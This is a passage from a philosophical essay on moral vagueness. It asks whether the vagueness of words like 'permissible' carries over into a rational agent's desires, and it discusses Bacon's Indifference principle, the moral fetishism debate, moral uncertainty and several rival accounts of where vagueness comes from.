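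This explains why Darryl's question stays open after the question about Harry has closed, but an open question need not involve a preference. Sud is curious whether Goldbach's conjecture is true but says he has no preference about the answer. Darryl could be curious about his 31 seconds in the same way without violating Indifference. Spencer's argument depends on Darryl's hope rather than his curiosity, and Sud's account explains the curiosity better than the hope.

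### Wanting true beliefs

Spencer thinks that some vague matters are worth caring about because they determine whether an activity succeeds. In race walking, for example, a walker has to keep at least one foot on the ground, and there are borderline cases of having both feet off it. So it can be borderline whether someone walked a whole course or ran part of it, and therefore whether she set a personal best. A person who race walks for its own sake may care about setting a personal best for its own sake, and this doesn't seem irrational.

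Truth plays a similar role in inquiry. Suppose you believe that Harry is bald and then find out that he has exactly 30,000 hairs, which makes him a borderline case. Bacon accepts that every proposition is either true or false, so your belief is one or the other, but you can't tell which from the precise facts. Spencer considers it obvious that you may rationally prefer it to be true. In the draft's example, several people guess the greatest number of hairs that someone could pluck from Spencer's head without making him bald, and between them they guess every number that might be right. On Bacon's assumptions, exactly one guess is correct, though nobody could know which. A guesser who cares about accuracy will hope that hers is the correct one.

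Spencer doesn't extend this to everything about belief. For example, it may be borderline whether a person believes something or merely imagines it, or whether she is confident enough to count as believing it. He is unsure whether it is rational to care if her attitude counts as belief once all the precise facts about it are known. He is sure only that it is rational to care whether what she believes is true.

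Bacon could reply that a rational person cares about something precise that makes truth irrelevant, just as an exact degree of painfulness seems to make it irrelevant whether a sensation is a pain. One of the two candidates Spencer considers is how well the evidence supports a belief. But it is doubtful that evidence is always precise, and people seem to care about evidence because they care about truth. If two beliefs had equally good evidence, it would still be reasonable to prefer having the true one.

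The other candidate is precise truth. A proposition is precisely true if it is true in every possibility that agrees with the actual one on all precise facts. The suggestion is that you should want your beliefs to be precisely true, and should stop caring whether a belief is true once you know that the precise facts don't settle it. Spencer replies that we would then expect a rational person to be equally confident of any two propositions that she knows the precise facts don't settle. But if Harry and Harrier are both borderline bald and Harry has fewer hairs, it is reasonable to be more confident that Harry is bald than that Harrier is. So truth still seems to matter to a rational person even when precise truth is absent.

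Spencer treats truth as one of his clearest cases, but it seems a weaker one than permissibility. Given the precise facts, hoping that your belief about Harry is true amounts to hoping that the threshold for baldness is at 30,000 hairs or above. Many people would find this as odd as a preference about the threshold for pain, and they can say that a good inquirer has nothing left to want once she knows the hair count. If Sud is right that it is confused even to wonder whether a borderline bald man is bald, hoping to be right about it seems no less confused. Caring about the truth of a borderline belief would be more natural if the subject already mattered, such as whether someone consented, but that example would not show that truth matters independently of morality.

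There is also a more technical argument that Indifference is inconsistent with Bacon's own assumptions about belief. Philosophers who work on epistemic utility assign a person's degrees of confidence a numerical score in each possibility, usually according to how close they are to the truth there. Suppose two possibilities, *z*₁ and *z*₂, agree on every precise fact but differ over whether Harry is bald. If Indifference applies to these scores, any given set of degrees of confidence must score the same in both, so the same degrees of confidence must be ideal in both. But the ideal degrees of confidence in *z*₁ are presumably those a rational person would have after learning that *z*₁ is how things are, and by the laws of probability she would then be certain of *z*₁. Similarly, the ideal ones in *z*₂ would make her certain of *z*₂. Nobody who obeys the laws of probability can be certain of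 both, because they exclude each other.

Bacon could avoid the contradiction by giving up the claim that rational degrees of confidence obey the laws of probability. Spencer describes a view, inspired by the philosopher Hartry Field, on which someone who knew Harry's exact hair count would have zero confidence that he is bald and zero confidence that he isn't. This view is mathematically well behaved and fits well with Indifference. But Bacon argues against it at length, and accepting it would mean he had to give up the observation that such a person is reasonably uncertain whether Harry is bald, which is part of the case for vague propositions.

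His better option is to say that Indifference doesn't apply to epistemic scores. Spencer finds this hard to accept, since if you would be more accurate in *z*₁ than in *z*₂ and nothing else favours either, it seems rational to prefer *z*₁. But someone could accept the scores as a measure of accuracy and still have no preference, if they don't already think accuracy about borderline matters is worth wanting. The technical argument therefore depends on much the same intuition as the simpler argument about truth.

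### The lack of a general account

Spencer's examples fall into two loose groups. Betterness, permissibility and tref seem to settle what to prefer, while truth and personal bests are standards of success. These descriptions don't give a test for new cases. Pain also seems to settle what to prefer, at least until one separates it from how much a sensation hurts, and someone could presumably make baldness a standard of success by inventing a game in which the aim is to be bald.

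Some of the exceptions may be neither moral nor intellectual. Sud suggests that questions about oneself and about consciousness also stay open in borderline cases, such as whether you would survive being split into two people or whether a developing fetus is conscious. Alpha enters the Cabinet, and it is not settled whether the person who comes out will be him. If it is also rational to keep caring about the answers to such questions, he may hope to survive even after he knows exactly what the machine does. These cases have little in common with tref, except that people care about them a great deal.

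Spencer admits he has no general account of when it is rational to care about something vague for its own sake, and doubts there is one. He compares this to asking when it is rational to care about something improbable for its own sake. Nobody has a special theory of that, because we would work out what is worth caring about in general and apply the answer to improbable things. He suspects the same is true of vague things.

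## Whether a good agent wants to do what is right as such

If there is no special theory of which vague things are worth caring about, then whether Darryl should care about permissibility for its own sake is an ordinary question about moral motivation. Philosophers have argued about that question since the 1990s, mostly without mentioning vagueness. They ask whether a good person wants to do what is right as such, or wants only things that are in fact right to pursue, such as a child's safety or a kept promise.

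The answer bears on whether vagueness in moral terms carries over into desires, because only the desire to do right as such has a moral word in its content. It also matters for Andrew Bacon's principle Indifference, which implies that a fully rational person never wants to act permissibly for its own sake. This implication is much easier to accept if good people don't want that anyway.

### The charge of fetishism

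Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that wanting to do right as such is a fetish. He was arguing against externalism, the view that moral judgements move people only with the help of some separate desire. *Smith on Moral Fetishism* (Lillehammer 1997) reconstructs the argument as a dilemma about someone who changes her mind. Suppose you have always voted for the libertarians, and a friend convinces you that it is right to vote for the social democrats. If you are good and strong-willed, you will now want to vote for them. Your old desire to vote for the libertarians can't explain this. A standing desire to do whatever is right can, but Smith thinks the externalist must then say that all of a good person's particular moral concerns derive from that one desire.

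Smith finds this repellent, and adapts an example from Bernard Williams to show why. A man can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning. If he wants to save his wife only because he wants to do what is right and believes that saving her is right, she is incidental to his thinking. Smith instead holds that a moral judgement by itself gives a rational person a new motive.

The example suggests that something is wrong with the husband but doesn't explain what. Howard's *Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right* (2021) offers an explanation that draws on Philippa Foot, Jonathan Dancy and Philip Stratton-Lake. Tallness measures height but has no height of its own. Rightness may similarly be only a measure of how strongly moral reasons support an act. If so, someone who wants rightness itself wants the measure, when only the things it measures deserve concern.

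This explanation closely resembles Spencer's argument that it is bizarre to care whether a sensation counts as a pain once you know how much it hurts. If permissibility is just a mark on a scale of moral support, Darryl's hope that he acted permissibly starts to look bizarre too. So Spencer's contrast between pain and permissibility holds only if crossing the mark matters in some further way. It may, because a father who crosses it has wronged his daughter and owes her something, while nothing comparable happens when a sensation becomes painful enough to count as a pain.

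### When other motives fail

Lillehammer replies that Smith's two examples aren't comparable, because the husband hasn't changed his values and so his case doesn't show what moves a good person who has. A closer comparison would be a man who always thought morality undemanding and comes to believe that it requires him to sacrifice everything he owns. If a general wish to do right motivates him until he learns to care about the cause, it seems harsh to call him a fetishist.

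The general wish to do what is right sometimes even seems better than the alternative. In one of Lillehammer's examples, a woman who is temporarily tired of her husband meets someone charming at a party. She judges that an affair would be wrong because of her husband's feelings. She doesn't care about his feelings at the moment, but she does want to do what is right, and this stops her. In another example, a father learns that his son is a murderer and believes that he ought to go to the police, although his son will be executed. Nobody would think better of the father for wanting to send his son to his death for its own sake.

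These replies seem to me decisive against the claim that the desire is always a fetish.

They leave open whether the desire to do what is right as such is a fetish when it is someone's only moral motive. Smith's fetishist has no other non-instrumental moral desire, but a parent can love her child for the child's own sake and also want not to wrong the child. Darryl seems to have both kinds of desire, so the charge of fetishism doesn't apply to him.

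The charge still influences a related debate about which right acts deserve praise. Lerm (2024), in *What is moral fetishism?*, reports that the Kantian answer, acts done because they are right, has lost support to the view that they are acts done for the features that make them right. Bosco (2025) questions whether the charge defeats externalism. Even if it did, it would not establish Indifference, which is a claim about irrationality, because a motive can deserve less praise without being irrational. To defend Indifference, Bacon needs an account of how reason can criticise what someone wants for its own sake. Smith offered such an account in *The Moral Problem*, but in *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024) he argues that it was wrong and looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

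### Wanting the right kind of act

Wanting only what is in fact right has its own problems. Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who treats his customers honestly because a reputation for honesty is good for business. He wants to deal honestly, which is right, but he doesn't care about morality. Paulina Sliwa argues that even better motives may lead someone to do the right thing only by accident. For example, someone moved by fairness alone would divide disputed land fairly even if doing so would have catastrophic effects.

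Howard thinks both sides have overlooked a third reading of "wants to do what is right", which linguists call nonspecific. In his example, Jules tries a Big Kahuna burger, which by definition has a slice of pineapple and hibiscus sauce, and now craves any burger with those ingredients. He has no particular burger in mind and doesn't think of what he wants as a Big Kahuna burger, yet it is true that he wants one. Someone could similarly want to perform acts of the right kind, because of the features that make them right, without thinking of them as right. This desire rules out the shopkeeper's selfish motive, and it doesn't distract anyone from fairness or a drowning wife. Howard doesn't fully endorse the nonspecific reading, because his case relies on contestable claims about how sentences about desire work.

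The nonspecific desire leaves the word "right" out of what the agent wants, but what the agent wants may still be vague. Howard assumes that an act is right when its right-making features are sufficient to outweigh its wrong-making ones, and that this sufficiency is what attracts the agent. If it is borderline whether Darryl may look away for 31 seconds, it is presumably borderline whether his reasons for doing so are sufficient.

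Darryl might instead be drawn to a kind of act with an exact boundary, such as diversions of up to 31 seconds in circumstances like his. Nothing about what he wants would then be vague, but it would be borderline whether the kind of act he wants is the right kind. So on Howard's reading, it would be borderline whether "Darryl wants to do what is right" is true.

### Whether moral uncertainty should guide action

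A person who wants to do right as such has a reason to be cautious when she is unsure what is right. Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson argue against such caution. In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, Harman (2015) describes someone who is 90 per cent sure that she is morally required to do something, though failing to do it would be only a minor wrong, and who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that doing it would be deeply wrong. Many philosophers, whose view Harman calls Uncertaintism, think she should avoid the risk by not doing it.

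Harman's main objection is that if what you should do, given your state of mind, depends on your moral beliefs, then someone who is certain of a false moral view and acts on it does what she should, and is therefore blameless. Harman thinks people who hold false moral views are often not blameless. Bob, for instance, has taught his son to drive and promised to teach his daughter. After hearing some conservative speeches, he is 10 per cent confident that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. Harman says he should teach his daughter anyway, and that she may reasonably resent him if he refuses.

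Barbara's case looks similar, but the verdict is different. She has promised to practise at a shooting range and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a cleaner is behind the targets. She shouldn't shoot, because she might kill someone. According to Harman, the risk of killing is her reason not to shoot, and the risk of doing wrong adds nothing to it. Harman's own view, Actualism, is that what a person should do usually depends on their non-moral beliefs and on what morality actually requires.

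Andrew Sepielli replies in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting* that the relevant probabilities can be epistemic probabilities, which depend on the evidence, rather than the agent's own degrees of confidence. If the speeches gave Bob no good evidence, his 10 per cent confidence presumably wouldn't excuse him.

Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, relies more directly on Smith. Martha prefers steak to tofu and, after studying the arguments, is almost certain that eating meat is permissible. Weatherson thinks that if she orders the tofu only to avoid the risk of doing wrong, she has the motive that Smith calls a fetish. Sepielli (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, disputes this argument. One natural reply is that Martha may be moved by the thought that the cow's life might matter a great deal, which is a concern about the cow.

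Weatherson also objects on logical grounds to the simplest principle of caution, which says that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is definitely permissible. Someone who is certain of this principle, and knows that eating the steak might be wrong and eating the tofu isn't, can infer that eating the steak is wrong, so she can't remain almost certain that it is permissible. Just as strangely, the principle would eliminate borderline cases. Darryl knows that it is permissible to keep watching, so he could infer that any diversion he has the slightest doubt about is impermissible.

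A defender of Indifference could use these views against the argument from betterness, which assumes that it is rational to prefer whichever outcome is better. The woman deciding whether to create a hundredth person could respond directly to how happy that person would be and ignore her uncertainty about which outcome is better.

This helps less than it might seem. Harman says her claims are about what people morally should do, not about how they can best pursue their goals. Her conclusion that moral beliefs are usually irrelevant to what someone should do doesn't imply that it is irrational to prefer the better outcome. Her distinction between moral and non-moral matters also differs from the one Indifference draws between vague and precise matters, since a non-moral matter, such as whether a toddler is close to a road, can be vague. And if it is borderline what morality requires of the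 woman, Actualism implies that it is borderline what she should do, even if she has kept all the vagueness out of her preferences.

### Desires on a supposition

Someone who does let moral uncertainty guide her needs a way to combine her reactions to different moral views. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, proposes that she ask how much she would want each option if a given view were true. This is different from asking how much value the view itself assigns to the option, which is the input for maximising expected moral value. Write *d*(*A* | *T*) for how much she desires option *A* on the supposition that moral view *T* is true, and *P*(*T*) for her confidence in *T*. The expected desirability of *A* is then

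*E*(*A*) = *d*(*A* | *T*₁) × *P*(*T*₁) + … + *d*(*A* | *T*ₙ) × *P*(*T*ₙ)

In Makins's example, a lottery winner is 40 per cent confident in an impartial view that favours giving her money to a malaria charity, and 60 per cent confident in a view that favours giving it to her family. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she wants to give to the charity to degree 50 and to her family to degree 30 if the impartial view is true, and to degrees 20 and 60 if the other view is true. Weighted by her confidence, the charity scores 20 + 12 = 32 and her family scores 12 + 36 = 48, so she should give to her family. The impartial view may rank the charity enormously higher, but her desire to give to it needn't be enormously stronger, because she can also care about things other than morality. The method also works for the Ten Commandments, which forbid acts without assigning them values.

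This is easy to apply to Darryl if vagueness is only ignorance of a hidden boundary. He wants to answer his 31-second message to degree 4 if answering is permissible and −6 if it isn't, and keeping watch has a desirability of 0. If *p* is his confidence that answering is permissible, the expected desirability of answering is 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 6, so he should answer when *p* is above 0.6.

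On J. Robert G. Williams's model, Darryl still has both suppositional desires, since 4 and −6 are his scores on different sharpenings, but there is no *p* to combine them with. On Bacon's view there is a *p*, because a rational person can have a definite degree of confidence in a vague proposition. But if Darryl knows all the precise facts, Indifference requires him to want the answer to the same degree, *d*, on both suppositions. The formula then gives *dp* + *d*(1 − *p*) = *d*, so his confidence about permissibility doesn't affect how much he wants the answer.

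An unknown moral view also differs from a borderline moral claim in a less technical way. If the lottery winner supposes that she has special obligations to her family, she supposes that their needs give her stronger reasons than a stranger's do, and she may come to want their security more for its own sake. If Darryl supposes that the limit is 40 seconds rather than 30, the risk to his daughter and the value of the message stay the same, and only the verdict changes. His desire can differ between the two suppositions only if he cares about the verdict. Makins's account therefore applies to borderline cases only for people who want to do right as such, or who want something else that depends on the verdict.

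The philosopher Richard Bradley doubts that desires on different suppositions are comparable. He treats a supposition as the standpoint from which someone compares options, not as part of what she compares. Makins replies that we make such comparisons constantly, as when someone finds a trip to the beach attractive if it is sunny and unattractive if it rains. A defender of Indifference might use Bradley's view to argue that the woman could prefer, from one standpoint, to create the hundredth person and, from the other, not to, without having any preference between two possibilities that agree on every precise fact. Spencer, however, treats a preference on a supposition as a preference between outcomes that include the supposition. Rejecting Spencer's treatment would mean revising the standard decision theory that Bacon wants to keep.

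### How much vagueness carries over

If good people want only what is in fact right, the vagueness of "right" doesn't carry over into their desires, but other vagueness may. Darryl wants to keep his promises, and it can be borderline whether he made one. He also has to weigh his daughter's safety against his message. If there is no exact fact about how much each matters to him, his preference about 31 seconds may be unsettled even though none of his desires contains a moral word.

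On Smith's own account, by contrast, a rational person's motives follow her moral judgements. A father who can't judge whether 31 seconds is permissible therefore gets no new motive from morality, and his other desires determine what he does.

Vagueness in moral terms carries over most directly into the desires of someone like Spencer's exhausted parent, because the vague limit is part of what she aims at. The fetishism argument gives her no reason to abandon this aim, since her love for her child doesn't derive from it.

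The woman at the party has the wish to do right as a reserve motive, and its vagueness usually makes no difference. An affair would clearly be wrong, so she clearly prefers not to have one. But suppose the stranger proposes only a long dinner, and it is borderline whether accepting would wrong her husband. As long as she is indifferent to his feelings, her wish to do right is her only motive for declining, so it is unsettled whether she prefers to decline.

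## Whether the source of moral vagueness settles the question

If it is borderline whether a long dinner with the stranger would wrong her husband, the woman at the party seems to have no settled preference about going, but this depends on why the case is borderline. If there is an exact point at which such dinners become wrong and she can't find it, then her wish to do right favours either going or not going, and she doesn't know which.

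Philosophers usually trace vagueness to one of three sources: limits on what people can know, the way they use words, or the world itself. Expressivists, who think a moral judgement is an attitude or a plan rather than a belief about moral facts, can trace moral vagueness to the attitude. Dougherty notes that the source need not be the same for every word, so "permissible" may be vague for a different reason from "bald". The table applies each account to Darryl's diversion.

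| Account | What makes 31 seconds a borderline case | What Darryl wants if he wants to act permissibly |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | There is an exact limit, and nobody can know whether 31 seconds exceeds it | To stay within that exact limit |
| Semantic | People's use of "permissible" leaves several limits open, some above 31 seconds and some below | To stay within a limit that nothing has fixed |
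| Worldly | The moral facts leave it open whether the diversion is permissible | A real moral feature, which his diversion neither clearly has nor clearly lacks |
| Expressivist | Darryl, or whoever is judging him, has an unsettled attitude to diversions of that length | To live up to standards that are themselves unsettled |

### A limit nobody can know

In lectures of 1704 and 1705, Samuel Clarke compared right and wrong to two colours that shade into each other so gradually that even a skilful eye can't find the boundary. He thought right and wrong were still as different as white and black. Dougherty reads this as an epistemic account of moral vagueness. The best-known modern version is Timothy Williamson's epistemicism, which holds that every vague word has an exact boundary that we cannot locate.

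According to Williamson, we don't know where the boundaries of vague words lie because those boundaries shift with small changes in usage. Suppose someone guesses that people are bald if they have fewer than 3,832 hairs, and happens to be right. If everyone had used "bald" very slightly differently, the boundary would have been at 3,831 hairs, and the same guess would have been wrong. Because the guess was right only by luck, the person who made it didn't know where the boundary was.

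If "permissible" works the same way and the limit is in fact 33 seconds, Darryl gets what he wants at 31 and 33 seconds, but not at 34. His desire is as precise as a driver's desire to keep within a speed limit she hasn't seen. Epistemicism therefore blocks transfer, because only ignorance carries over from the word to the desire. It also leaves Indifference with little plausibility.

But it is hard to believe that falling just short of an exact limit could matter much. Dougherty imagines compensating someone for a broken little toe with a certain number of milliseconds of pleasure. If there is an exact minimum, giving one millisecond less makes the act wrong. The philosopher Theodore Sider concludes more generally that an epistemicist has to attach less importance to some distinctions than people usually do.

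Constantinescu imagines a psychotherapist, Abe, who has promised his family a weekend without work. When a desperate patient phones, Abe is morally permitted to spend an hour with him but not eight. Constantinescu supposes that the limit is exactly four hours and that Mia, who has perfect moral judgement, knows this. She praises Abe if he leaves a nanosecond before the limit and blames him if he leaves a nanosecond after it. Constantinescu thinks something has gone wrong here, and proposes that two acts can't differ greatly morally unless they also differ greatly in their natural features.

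That principle is doubtful as a general rule. One vote can turn an electoral defeat into a victory, even though victory depends only on votes. An epistemicist can also use Hurka's degrees of seriousness to reply that staying a nanosecond too long is wrong but trivially so. This is sensible, but it moves her towards the view that moral aims are really graded, since it leaves little reason to care about merely crossing the limit.

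Schoenfield raises a deeper difficulty for the claim that the limit would move if usage changed. She imagines a community called Liberal, whose members confidently call 50-second diversions in cases like Darryl's permissible, while we confidently call them impermissible. If usage sets the boundary, "permissible" means something slightly different in each community, so both speak truly and don't really disagree. A moral realist, who thinks that moral facts don't depend on what anyone thinks or says, can't say instead that a 50-second diversion becomes permissible when a community approves of it.

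In her main example, Cheryl and her partner are agonising over whether it is permissible to end a pregnancy at 150 days to avoid missing a holiday with friends. A linguistic anthropologist brings them survey data on how people in their community use "permissible", and they work out from it that the word applies to the abortion. If Williamson's explanation covered moral words, they would now have their answer. Studying usage is a good way to settle whether someone is bald, but a ridiculous way to settle whether an abortion is permissible.

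The example bears on desires too. If Darryl's limit is 33 seconds only because of the way his neighbours talk, it is unclear why he should care about that limit for its own sake rather than the one that the people of Liberal have a word for. Schoenfield makes a similar point about a rival explanation, on which luck alone decides which exact property a vague word picks out. It is hard to see why the result of such a "reference lottery" should motivate anyone. So this version of epistemicism makes Darryl's desire precise but makes it look almost as odd as Bacon thinks it is.

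An epistemicist might do better to adopt Wasserman's proposal that evaluative words have exact meanings with hidden boundaries. The epistemicist could then add that moral words keep their reference when usage shifts slightly. Dougherty compares moral words to "orangutan". If orangutans form a natural kind with an exact boundary, people who wrongly exclude a few of the animals can still mean the same thing by the word. Permissibility could likewise have an exact boundary that does not depend on usage, and caring about that boundary would be no odder than caring about any other moral fact.

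Sud objected to Wasserman that our ignorance then needs another explanation, since Williamson's no longer applies. Schoenfield argues that without some special explanation, the view amounts to denying that there is any moral vagueness, rather than accounting for it. Nobody knows how many stars there are, but that doesn't make the number vague. The difference hardly matters for Darryl, because what he wants is precise either way.

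### Several limits left open

On semantic accounts, words are vague because their users never settled on exact boundaries. The philosopher David Lewis called this "semantic indecision". As people use the word, "permissible" clearly applies to one-second diversions and not to five-minute ones, but nothing about that use sets the limit at 30 seconds rather than 33.

On this account, vagueness easily carries over into Darryl's desire, because he relied on the word to set a limit and usage hasn't fixed one. One can describe him as having a single vague desire, with a utility function for each sharpening, or as being unsettled between many precise desires. The vagueness carries over on either description, so semantic accounts fit best with the view that desires inherit it.

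But they also make the desire look strange. Dougherty imagines someone looking at a reddish-orange patch, unsure whether to call it red. Once she accepts that the conventions for "red" don't cover it, she has nothing left to worry about, since she can see what the patch looks like. Now suppose she is deciding whether she may destroy a 19-week-old fetus and learns that the conventions for "permissible" don't cover the case. She could know all the biology and linguistics and still not know what to do.

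Schoenfield explains the contrast much as Sud explains why some questions stay open. If I tell you that my neighbour is the tall one in the crowd, I could just as well identify him in some other way, but often nothing can replace an answer to whether an act is permissible.

Dougherty also describes someone who is ordered to "bring the red object" and finds two objects, both borderline red. He is stuck and perhaps annoyed, but has no deep problem, because whoever gave the order worded it badly. Someone who avoids impermissible acts only because he has been told to could be in the same position, but a father who worries that he wronged his daughter doesn't seem to be.

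Dougherty takes this contrast as a reason to doubt that undecided usage fully explains moral vagueness. One could instead conclude that the leftover worry is confused. A semantic theorist who concludes this can hold both that Darryl's desire inherits the vagueness of "permissible" and that he would drop the desire if he were rational and knew all the precise facts. A semantic account is therefore compatible with both inherited vagueness and Indifference. It describes the desire without establishing whether the desire is reasonable.

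Sometimes, though, it makes sense to care where a word's boundary falls. Dougherty mentions theories on which an act is permissible only if a religious law or a hypothetical contract allows it. If the text forbids destroying "any fetus that is a person", the vagueness of "person" makes "permissible" vague too, and anyone who respects the text has a reason to care what its words cover. Schoenfield similarly accepts that some duties, such as the duty not to be rude, rest on convention. The anthropologist's survey would be relevant in those cases.

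Many realists would still like a semantic account of the remaining cases. In *Towards a Realist Shifty Semantic Account of Moral Vagueness*, Wen (2024) holds that usage can move the boundary of "permissible" without controlling it. Wen models this on Gareth Evans's theory of how names change their reference. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland. It came to name the island after a misunderstanding spread and people associated more and more descriptions of the island with the name. Speakers contributed to the change without being able to direct it, much as people contribute to global warming without being able to choose the temperature. Wen therefore argues that survey data alone wouldn't establish what "permissible" applies to.

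This reply isn't convincing. The anthropologist could add to her folders whatever else fixes the reference of the word, such as its history. Unless some of these facts are moral, Cheryl and her partner could still answer a moral question without any moral thinking. Wen also concedes that robust realists, who put moral properties in the basic structure of the world, will find the account hard to accept. Minimal realists, for whom "it is a fact that genocide is wrong" means no more than that genocide is wrong, can accept it more easily.

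Rohan Sud's *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness* (2019) takes the opposite approach. As Wen reports, Sud holds that slight changes in usage would not change what moral words mean, because their meanings depend on their role in reasoning. On this view, the correct interpretation of "wrong" is the one that makes people's inferences with it as rational as possible. When several interpretations do this equally well, it is indeterminate which is correct. If limits of 30 and 40 seconds do it equally well, a survey will not settle which is correct.

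Sud's account protects morality from the anthropologist, but it doesn't make Darryl's hope much easier to understand. None of the tied limits has what Dougherty calls a "special ethical glow". Darryl could know that his diversion falls within one limit and outside another, and that neither is more the real limit than the other, so it isn't obvious what he would still be hoping for.

### Vagueness in the world

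Schoenfield thinks that realists have to look beyond language and knowledge. She argues that if moral properties belong to the basic structure of the world, and moral words are vague, then the vagueness is in the world too. Her test comes from Elizabeth Barnes, who counts vagueness as worldly if it would remain for people who knew everything and spoke a perfect language. A perfect language has all the words that a complete description of fundamental reality needs, and no others. Schoenfield's argument works by elimination:

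1. If robust realism is true, a perfect language contains moral words, because a description without them would leave something out.
2. If moral vagueness isn't in the world, it comes from our language or from our ignorance.
3. If it comes from our language, small changes in usage either change what "permissible" refers to or don't.
4. If they do, people could answer moral questions by studying usage, and they can't.
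5. If they don't, something other than usage fixes the reference. Either this selects one exact property, and then the word isn't semantically vague, or it selects none, and then the word would be vague even in a perfect language.
6. If the vagueness comes from our ignorance, something must explain why this ignorance is special, and none of the available explanations suits a realist.

Premise 5 needs the most defence. Suppose all the limits from 30 to 40 seconds are equally good candidates. If a community could rule out those above 35 by the way it talked, usage would change the word's reference after all, and the anthropologist example could apply again. If even complete agreement among speakers could not rule them out, it is hard to see how any change in language could make the word exact.

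Sud's account challenges this premise. Schoenfield considers a similar account by Ralph Wedgwood, and argues that if it is indeterminate which property makes moral reasoning correct, the world is already vague. A defender of Sud might answer that the world contains several exact properties and a definite tie between them, and that perfect speakers could name each one. The two sides would then disagree about whether a complete description of the world needs a single word for permissibility. A robust realist will probably say it does, because she thinks people who ask what they may do are all asking about the same thing.

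The support for Premise 6 depends on which explanations Schoenfield considers. She rejects Williamson's because it relies on shifting reference. She also rejects one from Roy Sorensen, who holds that nothing in the world makes borderline truths true, so we can't know them through causal contact with whatever makes them true. Realists don't think people learn moral truths through causal contact, so its absence can't explain why borderline moral truths are unknowable. Schoenfield admits she hasn't covered every possible view, and John Hawthorne has since defended another form of moral epistemicism. According to Wen, Hawthorne thinks an omniscient being could know the exact limits, though humans can't without help.

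If Schoenfield is right, Darryl wants one definite thing, but it is unsettled in the world itself whether he has it. Barnes and J. Robert G. Williams, whom Dougherty quotes, describe such cases as having two possible states of affairs, where it is "simply unsettled which in fact obtains". Transfer is strongest here, because neither better words nor more knowledge would make the desire precise.

Worldly vagueness also fits the view that permissibility is an exception to Indifference, since Darryl's hope is plainly not about a word. But it doesn't establish that view, since Bacon's account of vagueness isn't about words either. The hope looked odd on some of the other accounts because the limit depended on usage, or because several limits were equally good candidates. An epistemicist who believes in a single limit independent of usage avoids both problems, so she can defend the hope as well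 as Schoenfield can.

It is less clear that realists can accept vague moral properties. Constantinescu presents a dilemma for non-naturalists, who think that moral properties are real and can't be reduced to natural ones. Permissibility is either vague or exact. If it is vague, he suggests, it resembles blueness, which covers many exact shades but has no exact boundaries. To be blue is to have one of those shades, and permissibility would similarly match a long list of exact alternatives. A naturalist could then say that permissibility is just that list.

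If permissibility is exact, non-naturalists can accept the sharp limit that makes a single nanosecond matter so much in Abe's case. Otherwise, they can say there are many slightly different exact properties and "permissible" doesn't determinately pick out any one of them. Constantinescu doubts that they could explain why moral reality would contain so many similar properties.

Constantinescu's argument against vague properties seems the weaker half of his dilemma. Non-naturalists already accept that moral facts depend on natural ones but deny that the two are identical, so a matching list raises little new difficulty for them. They can also say that the items on the list are themselves exact, irreducible moral properties. Constantinescu replies that it is then hard to explain why the items belong together. Carrie's rescue of a drowning baby and Dana's defence of a friend both belong under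 "courage", but the obvious way to describe what they share is to call both "courageous", which is again a vague general word. A non-naturalist who accepts worldly vagueness can agree and treat the vague property as the basic one.

Schoenfield allows that people who can't believe in vagueness in the world itself may take her argument as a reason to reject robust realism, or to deny that morality is vague. Constantinescu suggests that moral vagueness is easier to explain for philosophers who don't believe in independent moral properties.

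### If a moral judgement is an attitude

For an expressivist, to judge an act wrong is roughly to disapprove of it or to plan to avoid it. Constantinescu points out that ambivalence is often the right attitude to a hard case, at least for a while. We admire decisive people, but we also criticise those who don't feel the force of opposing considerations. Darryl may be comfortable with a diversion of ten seconds, ashamed of one that lasts two minutes, and torn about one that lasts 31 seconds. On this account, for him to find the 31-second case borderline is to be torn about it.

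The attitude is then vague from the start, and "permissible" is vague because it expresses attitudes like this one, so no vagueness transfers from the word to the attitude. The result is much like inherited vagueness, since Darryl's motives are unsettled in the middle of the series, but here the attitude's vagueness explains the word's. Dougherty finds the same order of explanation in a theory of Lewis's that does allow facts about value. According to Lewis, something is valuable to you if you would desire to desire it, given full information and a vivid idea of what it is like. If those desires can be vague, their vagueness might explain why it is vague what is valuable. Dougherty sees some promise in this, but warns that the most developed theory of vague attitudes, Stephen Schiffer's, is about partial belief and not desire.

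MacFarlane treats vagueness in general as indecision about where to draw a line. A speaker who knows how many hairs Harry has and still can't say whether he is bald just hasn't decided where to draw it. This makes "bald" and "permissible" vague in the same way, but the decisions are very different. The speaker can draw the line for baldness wherever is convenient, but a father who drew the line for permissible diversions at 31 seconds because he had just looked away for 31 seconds would be cheating. Rosanna Keefe, whom Constantinescu quotes, says that the indecision behind vagueness isn't "a lazy indecision which is waiting to be resolved".

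Nicholas Baima argues that expressivism can't adequately account for moral vagueness. Wen reports that he thinks cognitivism, which treats moral judgements as beliefs, can. One difficulty is that several different judgements seem to call for much the same attitude. Darryl might think it borderline whether his diversion was permissible, or be unsure whether it was, or be certain that it was a trivial wrong. Someone who believes in moral facts can easily tell these judgements apart, but an expressivist has to do so with attitudes alone, and mild disapproval seems to fit all three.

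Dougherty lists some of the expressivist's options. One is to identify a borderline judgement with uncertainty, though this first requires an account of moral uncertainty. Others are to appeal to some additional attitude, to ambivalence, or to indeterminacy about which attitude a person has. Ambivalence seems promising because it differs from mild disapproval, which needn't involve any pull in the other direction, but people can also be ambivalent when nothing is borderline. A father who learns that his son is a murderer may be torn about going to the police and yet be certain that he ought to go.

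An expressivist must also make sense of Darryl's hope that he acted permissibly. If the limit depends on his attitudes, it seems that he could get what he wants by becoming more lenient. Expressivists usually reply that he already disapproves of any father who relaxes his standards to excuse himself, including his own future self.

This explains why he can't satisfy the desire by changing his mind. The explanation is less helpful at 31 seconds, where his present standards don't settle whether the diversion was permissible and there may be nothing definite for him to hope for. His apparent hope that it was permissible may instead be difficulty deciding whether to forgive himself, which is compatible with Indifference.

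## How to act when an objective is neither clearly met nor clearly missed

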